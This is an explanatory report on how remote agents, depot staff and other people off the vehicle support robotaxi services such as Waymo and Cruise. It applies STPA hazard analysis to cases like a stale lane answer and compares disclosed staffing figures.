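# Remote assistance and fleet operations as part of robotaxi safety

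## How people and procedures off the vehicle support a robotaxi

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver on board. Passengers hail one through a phone app, and the hardware and software on the vehicle, called the automated driving system (ADS), do the driving. Waymo, one of the main operators in the United States, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In its February 2026 blog post *Advice, not control*, Waymo said it had 3,000 vehicles, provided more than 400,000 rides a week, and had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time.

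A remote agent is a person who advises a driverless vehicle from elsewhere, usually an operations centre. Other staff talk to passengers, deal with crashes, fetch stranded cars, prepare cars for service, and write the software. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026 from seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla, and Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless trucks.

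### A day in service

The day described below is a composite. Most of its details come from Waymo's accounts of its own service, so they show how the company intends the work to be done, and actual practice sometimes differs.

A robotaxi starts the morning on a charger at a depot. In its letter to the senator, Waymo said the workers who support its service include mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, and service specialists who get vehicles ready for passengers. The company did not set out the checks a car must pass before it leaves. Someone still has to decide whether the car is fit to go, and if they miss a worn tyre or a dirty sensor, the ADS has to drive with it.

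Company staff also decide where the fleet may drive on a given day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the system may operate, and the company can narrow it. In its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo wrote that it may restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather.

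Passengers book rides to destinations inside the approved area. If a passenger forgets her seat belt, the car plays an alert, and a rider support agent may speak to her through the cabin speakers. Rider support works around the clock and typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds. If agents see what looks like a crime on board, they end the trip so that the car pulls over, and they call 911.

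Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an odd pattern. The ADS sends a request to a remote agent to confirm which lane the cones close. The agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D graphic of what the ADS has detected, and can rewind the video. The agent may then mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The ADS keeps driving while it waits, and it can reject the advice. According to Waymo, agents answer within seconds, and the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before any agent has replied. Agents return to a pool after each answer instead of watching particular cars, and their next request may come from a car in another city.

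If a van clips a Waymo robotaxi's rear bumper, the automated driving system (ADS) pulls over and the case goes to Waymo's Event Response Team, senior agents with extra training. They ask the passenger about injuries, call an ambulance if needed, and talk to police officers through the car's speakers or a phone hotline. They can authorise an officer to switch the car to manual mode and drive it out of the way. If the ADS cannot continue, staff can hail the passenger another car, and Waymo sends a roadside crew or a tow truck for the first one. Waymo can also quickly reroute the rest of the fleet when one vehicle meets an unplanned road closure.

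In the evening the car returns to the depot. Staff use cabin cameras to find lost property and check that the car is clean, and remote agents do some of the cleanliness checks. Overnight, while the car charges, engineers may load a new software release. Waymo told Markey that in every release cycle it validates that the system performs as designed, which includes refusing unsafe path suggestions. A flaw in a release can put the same mistake into every car that receives it, so it can affect far more cars than a remote agent's answer to one car at one set of roadworks.

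### The driving task and the minimal risk condition

The ADS's part of this work is called the dynamic driving task. It consists of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road from moment to moment, but not choosing the destination. The term comes from standard J3016, published by the engineering society SAE International. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

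For a taxi, the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 matters most. *Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* (Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2021) explains that a Level 3 system performs the whole driving task but relies on a person to take over when it fails or is about to leave its design domain. A system at Level 4 or above must handle these situations itself by reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for a vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip. California's regulation, which Waymo quotes in its filing, uses the looser wording "a low-risk operating condition" and does not mention stopping.

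The minimal risk condition has two limits that a passenger might not expect. First, the vehicle needs a working ADS to reach one, so Hoffmann and Diermeyer distinguish it from the cruder emergency measures that must stop a car after a critical failure. Second, the stopped vehicle may block the road for others. With no driver to move it, the vehicle and its passengers are stranded, and safety then depends on people who have yet to arrive.

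### Remote assistance and remote driving

A person elsewhere can help a vehicle in two ways, and J3016 separates them by who performs the dynamic driving task.

During remote assistance, the ADS continues to perform the driving task. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2023), adapting SAE's wording, defines remote assistance as the event-driven provision of information or advice, and excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention. For example, an agent gives remote assistance by telling a car which lane is closed by cones.

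In remote driving, the person takes over some or all of the driving task in real time. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), a glossary entry that reproduces SAE's definition, adds that the remote driver has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, told Markey that when everything else has failed, its agents may take direct control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph, so that it doesn't have to wait in a bad spot for a field crew.

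The distinction matters most when communication is delayed. A remote driver who steers by old video may hit something, whereas a late answer from a remote agent should only keep the car waiting, provided that the ADS checks each answer against the road. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their ADS would ignore dangerous advice. His office replied that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

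The line between remote assistance and remote driving is not always clear. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool that lets an Event Response agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to clear a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, the company had used the tool only in training. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman accepts that Waymo's agents are not full teleoperators but argues that the company has remote human drivers "in a very real sense". That seems too strong when an agent only answers a question about cones. It is more convincing when an agent proposes the path, because a person then decides where the car goes, even though software does the steering.

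Inconsistent terminology makes the argument harder to follow. Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues found in *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) that companies, academics and journalists used terms such as "teleoperation", "remote control" and "remote supervision" without an agreed meaning. SAE avoids "teleoperation" for that reason.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

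The safety of a self-driving car depends on many people who never touch the wheel, and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the most developed explanation of why. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that traditional accident models suit fairly simple machines whose physical parts fail, but explain much less once software and human decisions are involved. Some accidents arise from the way components interact, even when each component works.

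*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. A more expensive failure was the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew to expect these signals but had not included them in the software requirements, so the software registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the ground.

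A conventional hazard analysis would have had trouble with either. It splits a system into parts, estimates how likely each part is to fail, and combines the results. That works as long as the parts behave the same alone as together and no feedback runs between them. Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem. In her view, an accident can happen because nothing in the system kept it within safe limits, whether or not a part broke. STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method she built on this idea, examines how each control action could be unsafe.

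Four terms describe any act of control, and a yes-or-no question to a remote agent, such as "Is the right lane open?", illustrates all four. Remote agents answer such questions as part of their job. May Mobility, a robotaxi company based in Michigan, wrote that its agents may approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes and that may take it outside its pre-approved behaviour.

- The **controller** is any person, organisation or software that acts on a process to keep it within safe limits. In this case it is the agent, and the process is the car's passage through the roadworks.
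- The **control action** is what the controller sends to the process: the answer "yes" or "no".
- **Feedback** is the information that the controller receives about the state of the process. The agent has the video, the 3D graphic and the question itself.
- The **process model** is what the controller believes about the process, and the basis on which it chooses its actions. The agent believes, say, that the lane is open and that nobody is working in it.

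Suppose a worker drags a cone across the lane just after the last image reaches the agent's screen. The agent sees an open lane and answers "yes". That answer is correct for the image but wrong for the road, even though the camera, the network and the agent have all worked as they should. The outcome then depends on a second controller, the ADS, which has its own process model, built from its sensors. The ADS may well detect the cone and stay put. But it sent the question because it could not interpret the cones, so its check on the answer may be weakest exactly where it needed help.

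People away from the vehicle are especially prone to this kind of error. Hoffmann and Diermeyer point out that a remote operator's process model depends largely on the feedback they receive and how the screen presents it. Missing feedback can also change behaviour without anyone noticing. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The simulator left out the slight dip of the nose as a plane stops, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The better remedy was to give them the missing cue, since, as Leveson and Thomas note, sturdier pedals or stricter training would not have addressed the cause.

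### The controllers in a robotaxi service

Testing the ADS alone can show how the vehicle drives when the advice it receives, its maintenance and its software match the test conditions, but not what the service does when an agent misreads a scene, a depot sends out a faulty car or two teams give conflicting instructions, because those hazards arise from interactions between the ADS and the people who support it.

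Eight kinds of controller act on a robotaxi, directly or through one another.

| Controller | Example of a control action | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| ADS | Steers, brakes, pulls over | Sensor data, replies from remote agents |
| Remote agents | Answer a question, propose a path | Live video, 3D graphic, the request |
| Incident teams | Call an ambulance, authorise manual driving | Collision alerts, video, word from police and passengers |
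| Rider support | End a trip, tell a passenger to buckle up | Calls, seat belt sensors, cabin cameras |
| Depot and field staff | Hold a car back, drive a stranded car away | Inspections, fault reports, dispatch requests |
| Software engineers | Release or withdraw a software version | Test results, driving logs |
| Company management | Set staffing and the number of cars in service | Agents' workload, incident reviews |
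| Regulators | Grant, limit or suspend a permit | Crash reports, company filings |

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors in real time how busy its remote agents are. If they are overloaded, it can make fewer cars available, call in more agents or move work to another centre. Managers can take these steps even when no car has done anything wrong, so that the next request for help does not wait too long.

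A control structure is a diagram of all these controllers and the control actions and feedback that link them. Authority runs from top to bottom, so control actions go down and feedback goes up. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow means only that a channel exists, and that a message may still arrive late, get lost or be refused. Drawing the diagram can immediately expose a flaw, such as a controller who lacks the feedback to choose safely, or two who can send conflicting commands to the same car. For example, rider support might end a trip, prompting the car to pull over, while a remote agent is proposing a path out of that lane.

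## Hazard analyses of remote support

Several research groups have applied STPA, or similar hazard analyses, to remote support for driverless vehicles. They have identified many ways the support can go wrong but reported very little about how often it does.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps. The analysts start by identifying the losses they want to prevent. A loss is anything unacceptable to people with a stake in the system, such as a death, a damaged car or, if the company wants to include it, a ruined reputation. The analysts then derive hazards from the losses. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. In the handbook's example, the engineers of a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release counts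 as the hazard.

For a robotaxi service, four hazards cover most of the ground:

- H1: a vehicle comes too close to a person or object.
- H2: a vehicle stands where it blocks traffic or emergency crews.
- H3: a passenger in danger cannot leave the vehicle safely or get help.
- H4: a vehicle carries passengers although it is unfit for the road.

"Brake failure" is a cause, not a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Analysts who start from causes tend to overlook other ways the same hazardous state can arise. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, so H1 becomes "vehicles must keep a safe distance from people and objects". Leveson and Thomas also call for constraints that apply when prevention fails. For example, if a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, someone must find out and clear the road.

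The second step is to draw the control structure. Analysts assign each controller its responsibilities, identify the information it needs to fulfil them, and then decide what feedback will provide that information. In the handbook's example, an aircraft brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid. It must detect that the wheels are skidding, so it needs their speed as feedback. Working in this order helps to expose missing feedback, which is harder to spot if the analysts begin with the existing screens and sensors.

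In step three, the analysts take each control action and look for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. They check four possibilities:

- Nobody provides the action.
- Someone provides it, and it causes a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The description of an unsafe action has to include the situation, because an agent's "yes" is unsafe only in certain situations, such as when someone is standing in the gap. At this stage, analysts leave aside causes and existing safeguards, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains in applying the method to another field. Hoffmann and Diermeyer left known safety measures out of their analysis of remote driving to avoid missing better ones.

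In step four, the analysts write scenarios to identify causes. They follow the feedback path from the road up to the controller to explain why it would issue an unsafe action, and the control path back down to explain why a safe action might have no effect. Each scenario can lead to a design change, a new requirement or a test.

### The control structure of a robotaxi service

The table below lists the eight controllers of a robotaxi service again and adds a third column showing what each needs correct information about. This column matters most for what follows because many unsafe control actions begin when a controller has wrong information about one of these things.

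| Controller | Control actions | What its process model must get right | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Steer, brake, accelerate, stop; request help; reject advice | Where everything nearby is and how it moves; whether advice still applies | Sensors, self-diagnosis, replies from agents |
| Remote agents | Answer a question; mark a lane closed; propose or cancel a path | What is in the lane now; what the ADS has failed to detect | Live video, 3D graphic, confirmation of what the car did |
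| Incident teams | Call an ambulance; authorise manual driving; send a crew | Whether anyone is hurt or trapped; whether the ADS is still in control | Collision alerts, video, word from passengers and police |
| Rider support | End a trip; instruct a passenger; call 911 | Whether the passenger is in danger; whether it is safe to get out here | Calls, cabin cameras, the car's location |
| Depot and field staff | Release a car for service or hold it back; repair it; recover it | The state of tyres, lights and sensors; whether the last repair worked | Inspections, diagnostic logs, fault reports |
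| Software engineers | Release, restrict or withdraw a version | How the version behaves on real roads; which cars run it; whether agents' instructions match it | Tests, driving logs, reports from agents |
| Company management | Set staffing, service area and number of cars | How busy the agents are; what recent incidents have in common | Workload figures, incident reviews |
| Regulators | Grant, restrict or suspend a permit | What the service does in practice | Crash reports, filings, complaints from fire crews |

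Unlike an agent's answer, a depot release or software release is a permission that the car relies on for hours or weeks after people give it. Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations*, describe what a depot release should involve. A crew reads the car's diagnostic logs and checks items such as tyre pressure, the windscreen and the battery. The car's self-diagnosis cannot replace these checks, because without dedicated sensors it may not detect a cracked windscreen or a dead brake light. In their model, the fleet company does the simple maintenance, while the manufacturer updates the software and calibrates the sensors. A depot worker who clears a car therefore depends on the manufacturer to report what it has changed.

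Remote roles can also be divided differently. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) separates a remote operator, who attends to a single vehicle, from a fleet manager, who watches the whole fleet and can step in if needed. By contrast, remote staff at Cruise, a robotaxi company that operated in San Francisco, intervened only when a car requested it and did not continuously oversee its driving, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). In such a control structure, a remote agent has no reliable way to learn of a driving mistake that the ADS has not detected.

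### A worked example: the partly blocked lane

In this invented example, a furniture van stands half on the pavement of a two-way street with its loading ramp down, taking up a third of the lane. A robotaxi with one passenger stops 15 metres behind it. The ADS cannot determine whether the rest of the lane is usable, so it sends a remote agent a query about whether the car may use it. The agent can answer "yes" or "no", or propose a path that takes the car partly over the centre line.

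#### No answer

If remote support does not answer, the car waits. A wait of half a minute does little harm, but after several minutes it becomes hazard H2, because a fire engine may not be able to get past and the passenger may lose patience and step out into traffic.

When a car receives no reply to a request for help, the request may have been lost on a weak mobile connection, it may be waiting in a queue, or an agent may assume that a colleague has taken it. Agents may also learn to hold back, because Waymo's ADS resolves most of its requests before anyone replies and they have some reason to expect the same again. Or the agent may have answered promptly, but the reply never reached the car. Hiring more agents would shorten a queue but would not prevent lost replies, so the two need separate scenarios.

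The resulting constraint requires that if the ADS receives no answer within a set time, the request goes to another agent, and that after a second limit an incident team takes over. It also requires the agent's screen to show whether the car has received the answer. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) lists a safe stop after a lost connection among the protections on the vehicle. That helps a moving car, but in this case the problem is that the car has already stopped.

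#### The wrong answer

Suppose the agent answers "yes" although the end of the ramp juts into the gap. The ramp is thin and low, so image compression may have blurred it, or it may lie just outside the camera's view. If the software has the camera's position slightly wrong, the screen will show the ramp in the wrong place. Hoffmann and Diermeyer list all three errors for remote driving, but the same errors apply equally to someone who only gives advice.

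The agent may also have misunderstood the question. "May the car use this lane?" could mean "Is the lane open to traffic?" or "Is the gap wide enough?" If the agent answers the first question truthfully and the ADS treats the reply as an answer to the second, the misunderstanding occurs without any component failing.

There is some dispute over who should catch such an error. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, reports the industry's position that the computer remains in charge of driving when the remote operator has no steering wheel. If so, the ADS must measure the gap itself and stay out if the margin is too small, whatever the agent has answered. The question must also make clear what the agent is to judge. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* adds a speed limit that depends on how close the surrounding objects are, which would at least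 keep the vehicle slow if a mistake remained.

A wrong "no" is also hazardous because it leaves the car blocking the street. Training agents to refuse whenever they are in doubt would therefore mean fewer wrong "yes" answers but more blocked streets.

#### The answer that has gone stale

In this version the agent looks at the ramp first and sees nobody on it. They judge the width of the gap, look for oncoming traffic, and press "yes" five and a half seconds after they looked at the ramp. Data takes a quarter of a second to travel each way, so the agent's knowledge of the ramp is six seconds old when the answer reaches the car. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than eight metres in that time. A man carrying a chair has just come down the ramp into the lane.

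Latency accounts for only half a second of the six, so a faster network would barely help. One safeguard is to timestamp each answer and have the ADS discard old ones, but the timestamp must record when the agent began to look, not when the last image on the screen was captured. Because the video was live throughout, that image was only a quarter of a second old when the agent pressed the button, and using its time would make the answer appear recent. The constraint might then be that the ADS must not act on an answer if anything has entered the space the answer covers since the agent opened the request, or if a set time has passed since then.

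#### The path that stays in force

Finally, suppose the agent proposes a path over the centre line to get round the van, and the ADS accepts it but waits for an oncoming cyclist. The van drives off during the wait, but the path is still in force, so the car crosses into the oncoming lane unnecessarily.

The agent may not have seen the van leave because they had returned to the pool of available agents after sending the path. They may have seen it leave and cancelled the path, but the cancellation never reached the car. Or the engineers who designed the path tool may not have made its paths expire. Each possibility leads to the same constraint: a path must expire once the obstacle has gone, once the car has passed it, or after a set time.

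However, a simple timer would create a new unsafe control action. If the path expires when the car is halfway past the van, the car may stop in the oncoming lane. The constraint must therefore also require a car that has crossed the centre line to finish passing or return to its own lane, if the way is clear. In STPA, analysts often have to put a new safeguard through step three like any other control action.

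### Unsafe control actions in the rest of the service

The same check applies to people who never see the furniture van. The entries below are examples, and a full analysis would list several entries in most cells.

| Control action | Missing | Wrong | Badly timed | Too short or too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot staff hold a car back | A car with a dirty sensor carries passengers | They hold the wrong car, and the faulty one leaves | The hold reaches dispatchers after the car has left | Staff lift the hold before the repair is finished |
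| Engineers release a software version | A known fault stays in the fleet | The new version misreads a type of roadworks | Cars receive it before agents have instructions for it | A trial on a few cars ends before it has met heavy rain |
| Rider support ends a trip | A passenger stays in the car with an attacker | The car pulls over beside fast traffic | The order arrives while an agent is guiding the car | None: the order is a single command |
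| Incident team authorises manual driving | Police cannot move a car that blocks an ambulance | An officer drives off with someone trapped under the car | The officer takes the wheel before the ADS has released control | The authorisation stays open after the officer has left |
| Managers close a road to the fleet | Cars keep driving into a flooded street | The detour leads past a fire station | The closure comes after the first cars are stuck | Managers reopen the road while water is still on it |

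The badly timed release in the software row can be a hazard even if the software has no faults. The new version may drive better than the old one and still be hazardous for a week, because the agents expect the old version's requests and driving behavior.

### What the published analyses found

Hoffmann and Diermeyer's study of remote driving over a mobile network gives the best idea of how much work a thorough analysis takes. They used five conditions to describe the situations in which a command might be unsafe: whether the vehicle is moving, where other traffic is, how slippery the road is, whether there are signs or signals, and whether the lane bends. Each condition has two to four values, which makes 64 combinations, and they regard this as a simplification of real traffic.

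The analysis lists 17 unsafe control actions for the brake command alone. In four the operator fails to brake, in six the operator brakes too hard or too gently, in four the timing is wrong, and in three the operator releases the brake too soon. For one of the 17, failing to brake for an object ahead, the analysis gives 27 possible causes. Of these, 24 concern what the operator saw or believed, and include dirt on the lens, lost data and reflections on the screen. The other three concern training and routine.

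The paper counts types of cause, not events, and gives no causes for the case in which the operator brakes and the vehicle does not respond. Its counts therefore do not show that poor vision is behind most accidents in remote driving. The list of causes still applies well to remote assistance, because an agent who gives advice looks through the same chain of camera, network and screen. The unsafe brake commands mostly do not apply, since the agent has no brake pedal.

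Hoffmann and Diermeyer modelled one operator and one vehicle. In the same year, Kamaraj, Domeyer and Lee added a dispatcher in *Hazard Analysis of Action Loops for Automated Vehicle Remote Operation*, examining two control loops that link remote drivers, dispatchers and the vehicle's automation. They found familiar problems, such as operators who poorly understood the situation, and also found that control could be badly synchronised or misaligned. For instance, a dispatcher might send a car to its next passenger while a remote driver is still backing it out of a closed street, a conflict that an analysis with a single operator could not reveal.

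The largest study, *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024), models a service made up of 100 to 300 cars, an operations centre and a maintenance centre. In the model, remote staff can send commands to the cars but cannot drive them. The study combines STPA with older methods, and the STPA part alone includes 38 control actions and 35 kinds of feedback.

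The analysis is based on an event sequence diagram that Correa-Jullian and her colleagues presented in 2022. Such a diagram starts with an event, here a car driving to its destination without passengers, and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the trip went as planned. If it did not, the diagram branches on whether the ADS responded correctly and, if the ADS did not, on whether the remote operator sent the right command. The branches end in five outcomes, from a completed trip to a risk of collision. In this model the ADS is the first safety barrier and the remote operator is the second, and the car is at risk of a collision only if both fail.

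The two barriers are not independent. The 2022 paper also contains a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, for an operator who does not realise that a car needs help. One cause is that the car has sent incomplete or misleading information. Ma and colleagues likewise note that if the car's self-diagnosis misses an onboard fault, the remote operator is also much less likely to notice it. Multiplying the failure rates of the two barriers would therefore make the service look safer than it is.

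Ma and colleagues identified 43 hazards and 912 failure modes, or ways a failure can happen. They published 20 hazard scenarios relevant to remote operation and gave each a risk level from 1 to 5, based on how often it might occur, how well someone could control it, and how severe the result would be. Level 5 means that prevention has failed and people are in danger.

| Phase | Scenarios | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 |
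|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving without passengers | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Driving with passengers | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| After an incident | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

In 14 of the 20 scenarios, the operations centre fails to do something, such as send the right command or contact first responders. Communication between the car and the centre contributes to 16 scenarios. The level can depend heavily on whether a passenger is present. If the ADS fails to request help after an incident, the level is 3 for an empty car and 5 for an occupied one.

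The ranking is of limited use for setting priorities because half of the scenarios share the top level and none falls below 3. This is partly because the analysis errs on the side of overestimating risk. The scale also gives more weight to immediate emergencies than to mistakes with delayed effects. If the depot clears a car that has failed its inspection, the error falls into the lowest severity class because nothing happens immediately. These hazard results exclude inspection and maintenance, which are covered in separate papers, though the analysis acknowledges that poor maintenance may underlie many failures on the road.

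The model fleet also differs from some real services in that its remote operators monitor the cars continuously, and many of the scenarios consist of an operator overlooking something. Waymo's agents instead respond to requests, and in such a service the second barrier is often absent until the ADS requests it.

Ma and colleagues used the scenarios to derive more than 60 measures for fleet companies. The top priorities include managing organisational change, training remote staff, giving them decent working conditions, and keeping cars where they have a reliable connection. They ranked the measures by multiplying a score for safety by scores for cost, time and how often the company must repeat the measure. They also suggest that a fleet company should define its own, narrower operational design domain, so that a car does not go where the ADS can drive but nobody can reach the passenger.

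Software updates have had less attention. Lee and Madnick (2021) applied a version of STPA that covers both safety and security to over-the-air updates for mobility fleets. They identified more hazards with it than with the other method they tried, especially hazards that arise between organisations and people. They also compared the results with a past hack of a vehicle system and judged that their recommendations would probably have reduced the harm.

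In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) treat the remote operator and the ADS as a team and propose measuring factors that affect both, including the number of vehicles per operator, latency, screen design and the quality of procedures. The paper does not measure these factors itself. They note that an update can change who does what and make existing procedures out of date. They also doubt that remote staff can always limit themselves to non-urgent advice, because traffic situations are not always clearly urgent or non-urgent.

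Shipping companies face a similar problem as they prepare to supervise vessels from shore. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) proposes a shared database of hazards, with categories for faulty data links, badly designed screens and operators who misread data or do not know the vessel. Robotaxi companies could use a similar database to share hazards that each now has to discover for itself, such as a thin ramp disappearing in compressed video.

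### Limits of the method

The most common complaint about STPA is that it gives no probabilities. It can show that an outdated answer from remote support might lead a car into a man carrying a chair, but not whether a company should spend money on preventing that or on more tyre inspections. Chen, Jiao and Zhao (2020) object that STPA lacks the risk evaluation that most international safety standards require, so they combined it with an older method, failure mode and effects analysis. The STPA guide from the Finnish research institute VTT adds a way of prioritising results to the four basic steps.

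Leveson and Thomas reply that the missing probabilities would mean little. They argue that a failure has a probability only if it occurs at random, as when a metal part wears out, and that software and people do not fail that way. They are right that an invented probability is worse than none, and in 2022 Correa-Jullian and her colleagues found that the data needed to quantify their own diagrams had yet to be collected. But the argument goes too far for a service that already runs. Even though a software flaw may not be random, the situations that trigger it occur at some rate. A company that gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week can use STPA to choose which events to count, such as late answers from remote assistants.

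Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi (2025), who work on automated trains, write that an STPA can be only as good as its control structure diagram. The road studies support this, since analysts identified the conflict between dispatcher and remote driver once they had included a dispatcher in the diagram. Hoffmann and Diermeyer warn, however, that the more precisely analysts describe the traffic, the harder it becomes to be sure that they have covered everything.

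*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes a formal way to write scenarios so that reviewers can check them for completeness. This should help reviewers catch a missing cause for a control action that is already in the diagram. It is less likely to help when the analysts have forgotten a controller, such as the tow-truck company or the fire officer who waves the car back.

Outside researchers have a further difficulty because they do not have the companies' designs. Waymo wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it chooses among several hazard analysis methods, including STPA, which it has found important for complex systems. University researchers usually cannot look up how the ADS checks an agent's path, as Waymo's engineers can. In 2022, Correa-Jullian and her colleagues named limits on sharing proprietary data as an obstacle.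 Ma and colleagues built their model fleet largely from official guidance and safety reports that developers had published voluntarily. Their scenarios show what could happen in a plausible service, but they do not show that Waymo or Zoox has left any of them unaddressed.

In defense of STPA, Leveson and Thomas say that in every evaluation it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. In some tests, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found its cause. These are strong claims from the people who developed the method, and the extra scenarios it finds may be trivial.

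Specialists from NASA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities have also tried STPA on real systems. In a 2024 evaluation included in MIT's list of STPA publications, they compared the method with current practice and recent accidents, including those of the Boeing 737 MAX, and reported both benefits and limitations. Thomas co-wrote that evaluation and a 2023 blind comparison of STPA with an older method from the chemical industry, so neither is fully independent.

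The defenders' better argument, at least for outsiders, is that STPA does not need a finished design. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a rough diagram and adding detail as it becomes known. A regulator could start with the furniture van example and ask a company how old an answer may be before the ADS discards it, when that age starts being measured, and what ends a path once the agent has moved on to another car.

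## What companies have disclosed about their remote staff

An outsider judging whether a fleet has enough remote support would need to know how many agents are on duty, how many vehicles are on the road, how often those vehicles request help and how long agents take to respond. None of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned in February 2026 gave him all of this information. Cruise had disclosed more of it in November 2023, though mostly in reply to unwelcome press coverage.

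### Cruise's figures from 2023

About a month after a crash that led Cruise to ground its fleet, The New York Times reported that the company had 1.5 operations workers for each vehicle, and that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, responded in a Hacker News comment, and the company gave CNBC more figures. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* includes most of these replies. The figures count different things, so they are easy to mix up.

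| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4% of the time | Share of driverless time with a remote session open | Kyle Vogt, on Hacker News |
| Every 4 to 5 miles | Remote sessions | Cruise, to CNBC |
| Every 2.5 to 5 miles | Interventions by workers | Two people familiar with the operations, to The New York Times |
| 1 per 15 to 20 driverless vehicles | Remote agents | Tiffany Testo, a Cruise spokesperson |
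| 1.5 per vehicle | All operations staff | The New York Times |

Vogt objected to the word "intervened". In his account, quoted in Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system*, the newspaper's number measured how often cars opened a session, which they often did before it was certain they needed help. He said many cars resolved the matter before a person looked at it. Other sessions were quick requests for confirmation, and some took longer because the agent had to guide the car through a tricky situation. Teslarati treats the company's figure of four to five miles as a correction of the Times, but it falls within the newspaper's own range. The two sides disagreed less about the number than about whether opening a session counts as human intervention.

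Most of Cruise's 1.5 workers per vehicle must have done work other than remote assistance, presumably jobs such as charging, cleaning and recovering cars. This figure is the easiest to misread, because it can sound like three people steering every two cars. Half of Cruise's 400 cars were in San Francisco. At 1.5 workers per car, those 200 cars would have had 300 workers. At one remote assistance agent per 15 to 20 cars, only 10 to 13 agents would have been on duty at a time. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about four people on 40-hour weeks, so Cruise would have needed 40 to 55 agents in all for those cars.

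Cruise's figures also allow a rough estimate of its agents' workload. If each of an agent's 15 to 20 vehicles had a session open 2 to 4% of the time, the agent had on average 0.3 to 0.8 sessions open at any moment. The true workload was lighter, because the cars closed many sessions themselves. Assuming an average speed of 10 mph, which is plausible for a city but not Cruise's figure, a car opened a session every 24 to 30 minutes, and the session lasted between half a minute and a little over a minute.

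Vogt saw little reason to lower the remote assistance rate. He wrote that it was already so low that reducing it further would not save much money, and that having people review some situations was useful. Whether the rate was low enough from a safety standpoint depends on what the agents were deciding in those sessions, and Cruise published no breakdown of those decisions.

### Waymo's figures from 2026

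Waymo's blog post mentions 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles, and its letter to the senator gives more detail. About half of the agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. Outside vendors help run the overseas work, which Waymo says it directly supervises. The Event Response Team, which handles crashes, works only in the United States.

The 70 are only the people on duty at one time. By the same calculation as for Cruise, Waymo would need around 300 agents to keep 70 posts filled around the clock. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, and some of the requests the other agents handle are simple checks of whether a cabin is clean or occupied. So fewer than 70 are available at any moment to advise a car about a blocked lane, and Waymo has not said how many.

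The fleet has grown since the letter. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, puts it at 3,800 or more vehicles in September 2026, using a breakdown by city from Bloomberg. This total is rough because the table gives only minimum figures for ten of the cities or regions, which add up to 3,600, and "dozens" for the other four. If Waymo still had the 70 agents on duty that it had in February, there would have been about 54 vehicles per agent. But the company had told the senator that it would adjust staffing as its needs changed, so this ratio may never have been accurate.

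### What the ratio hides

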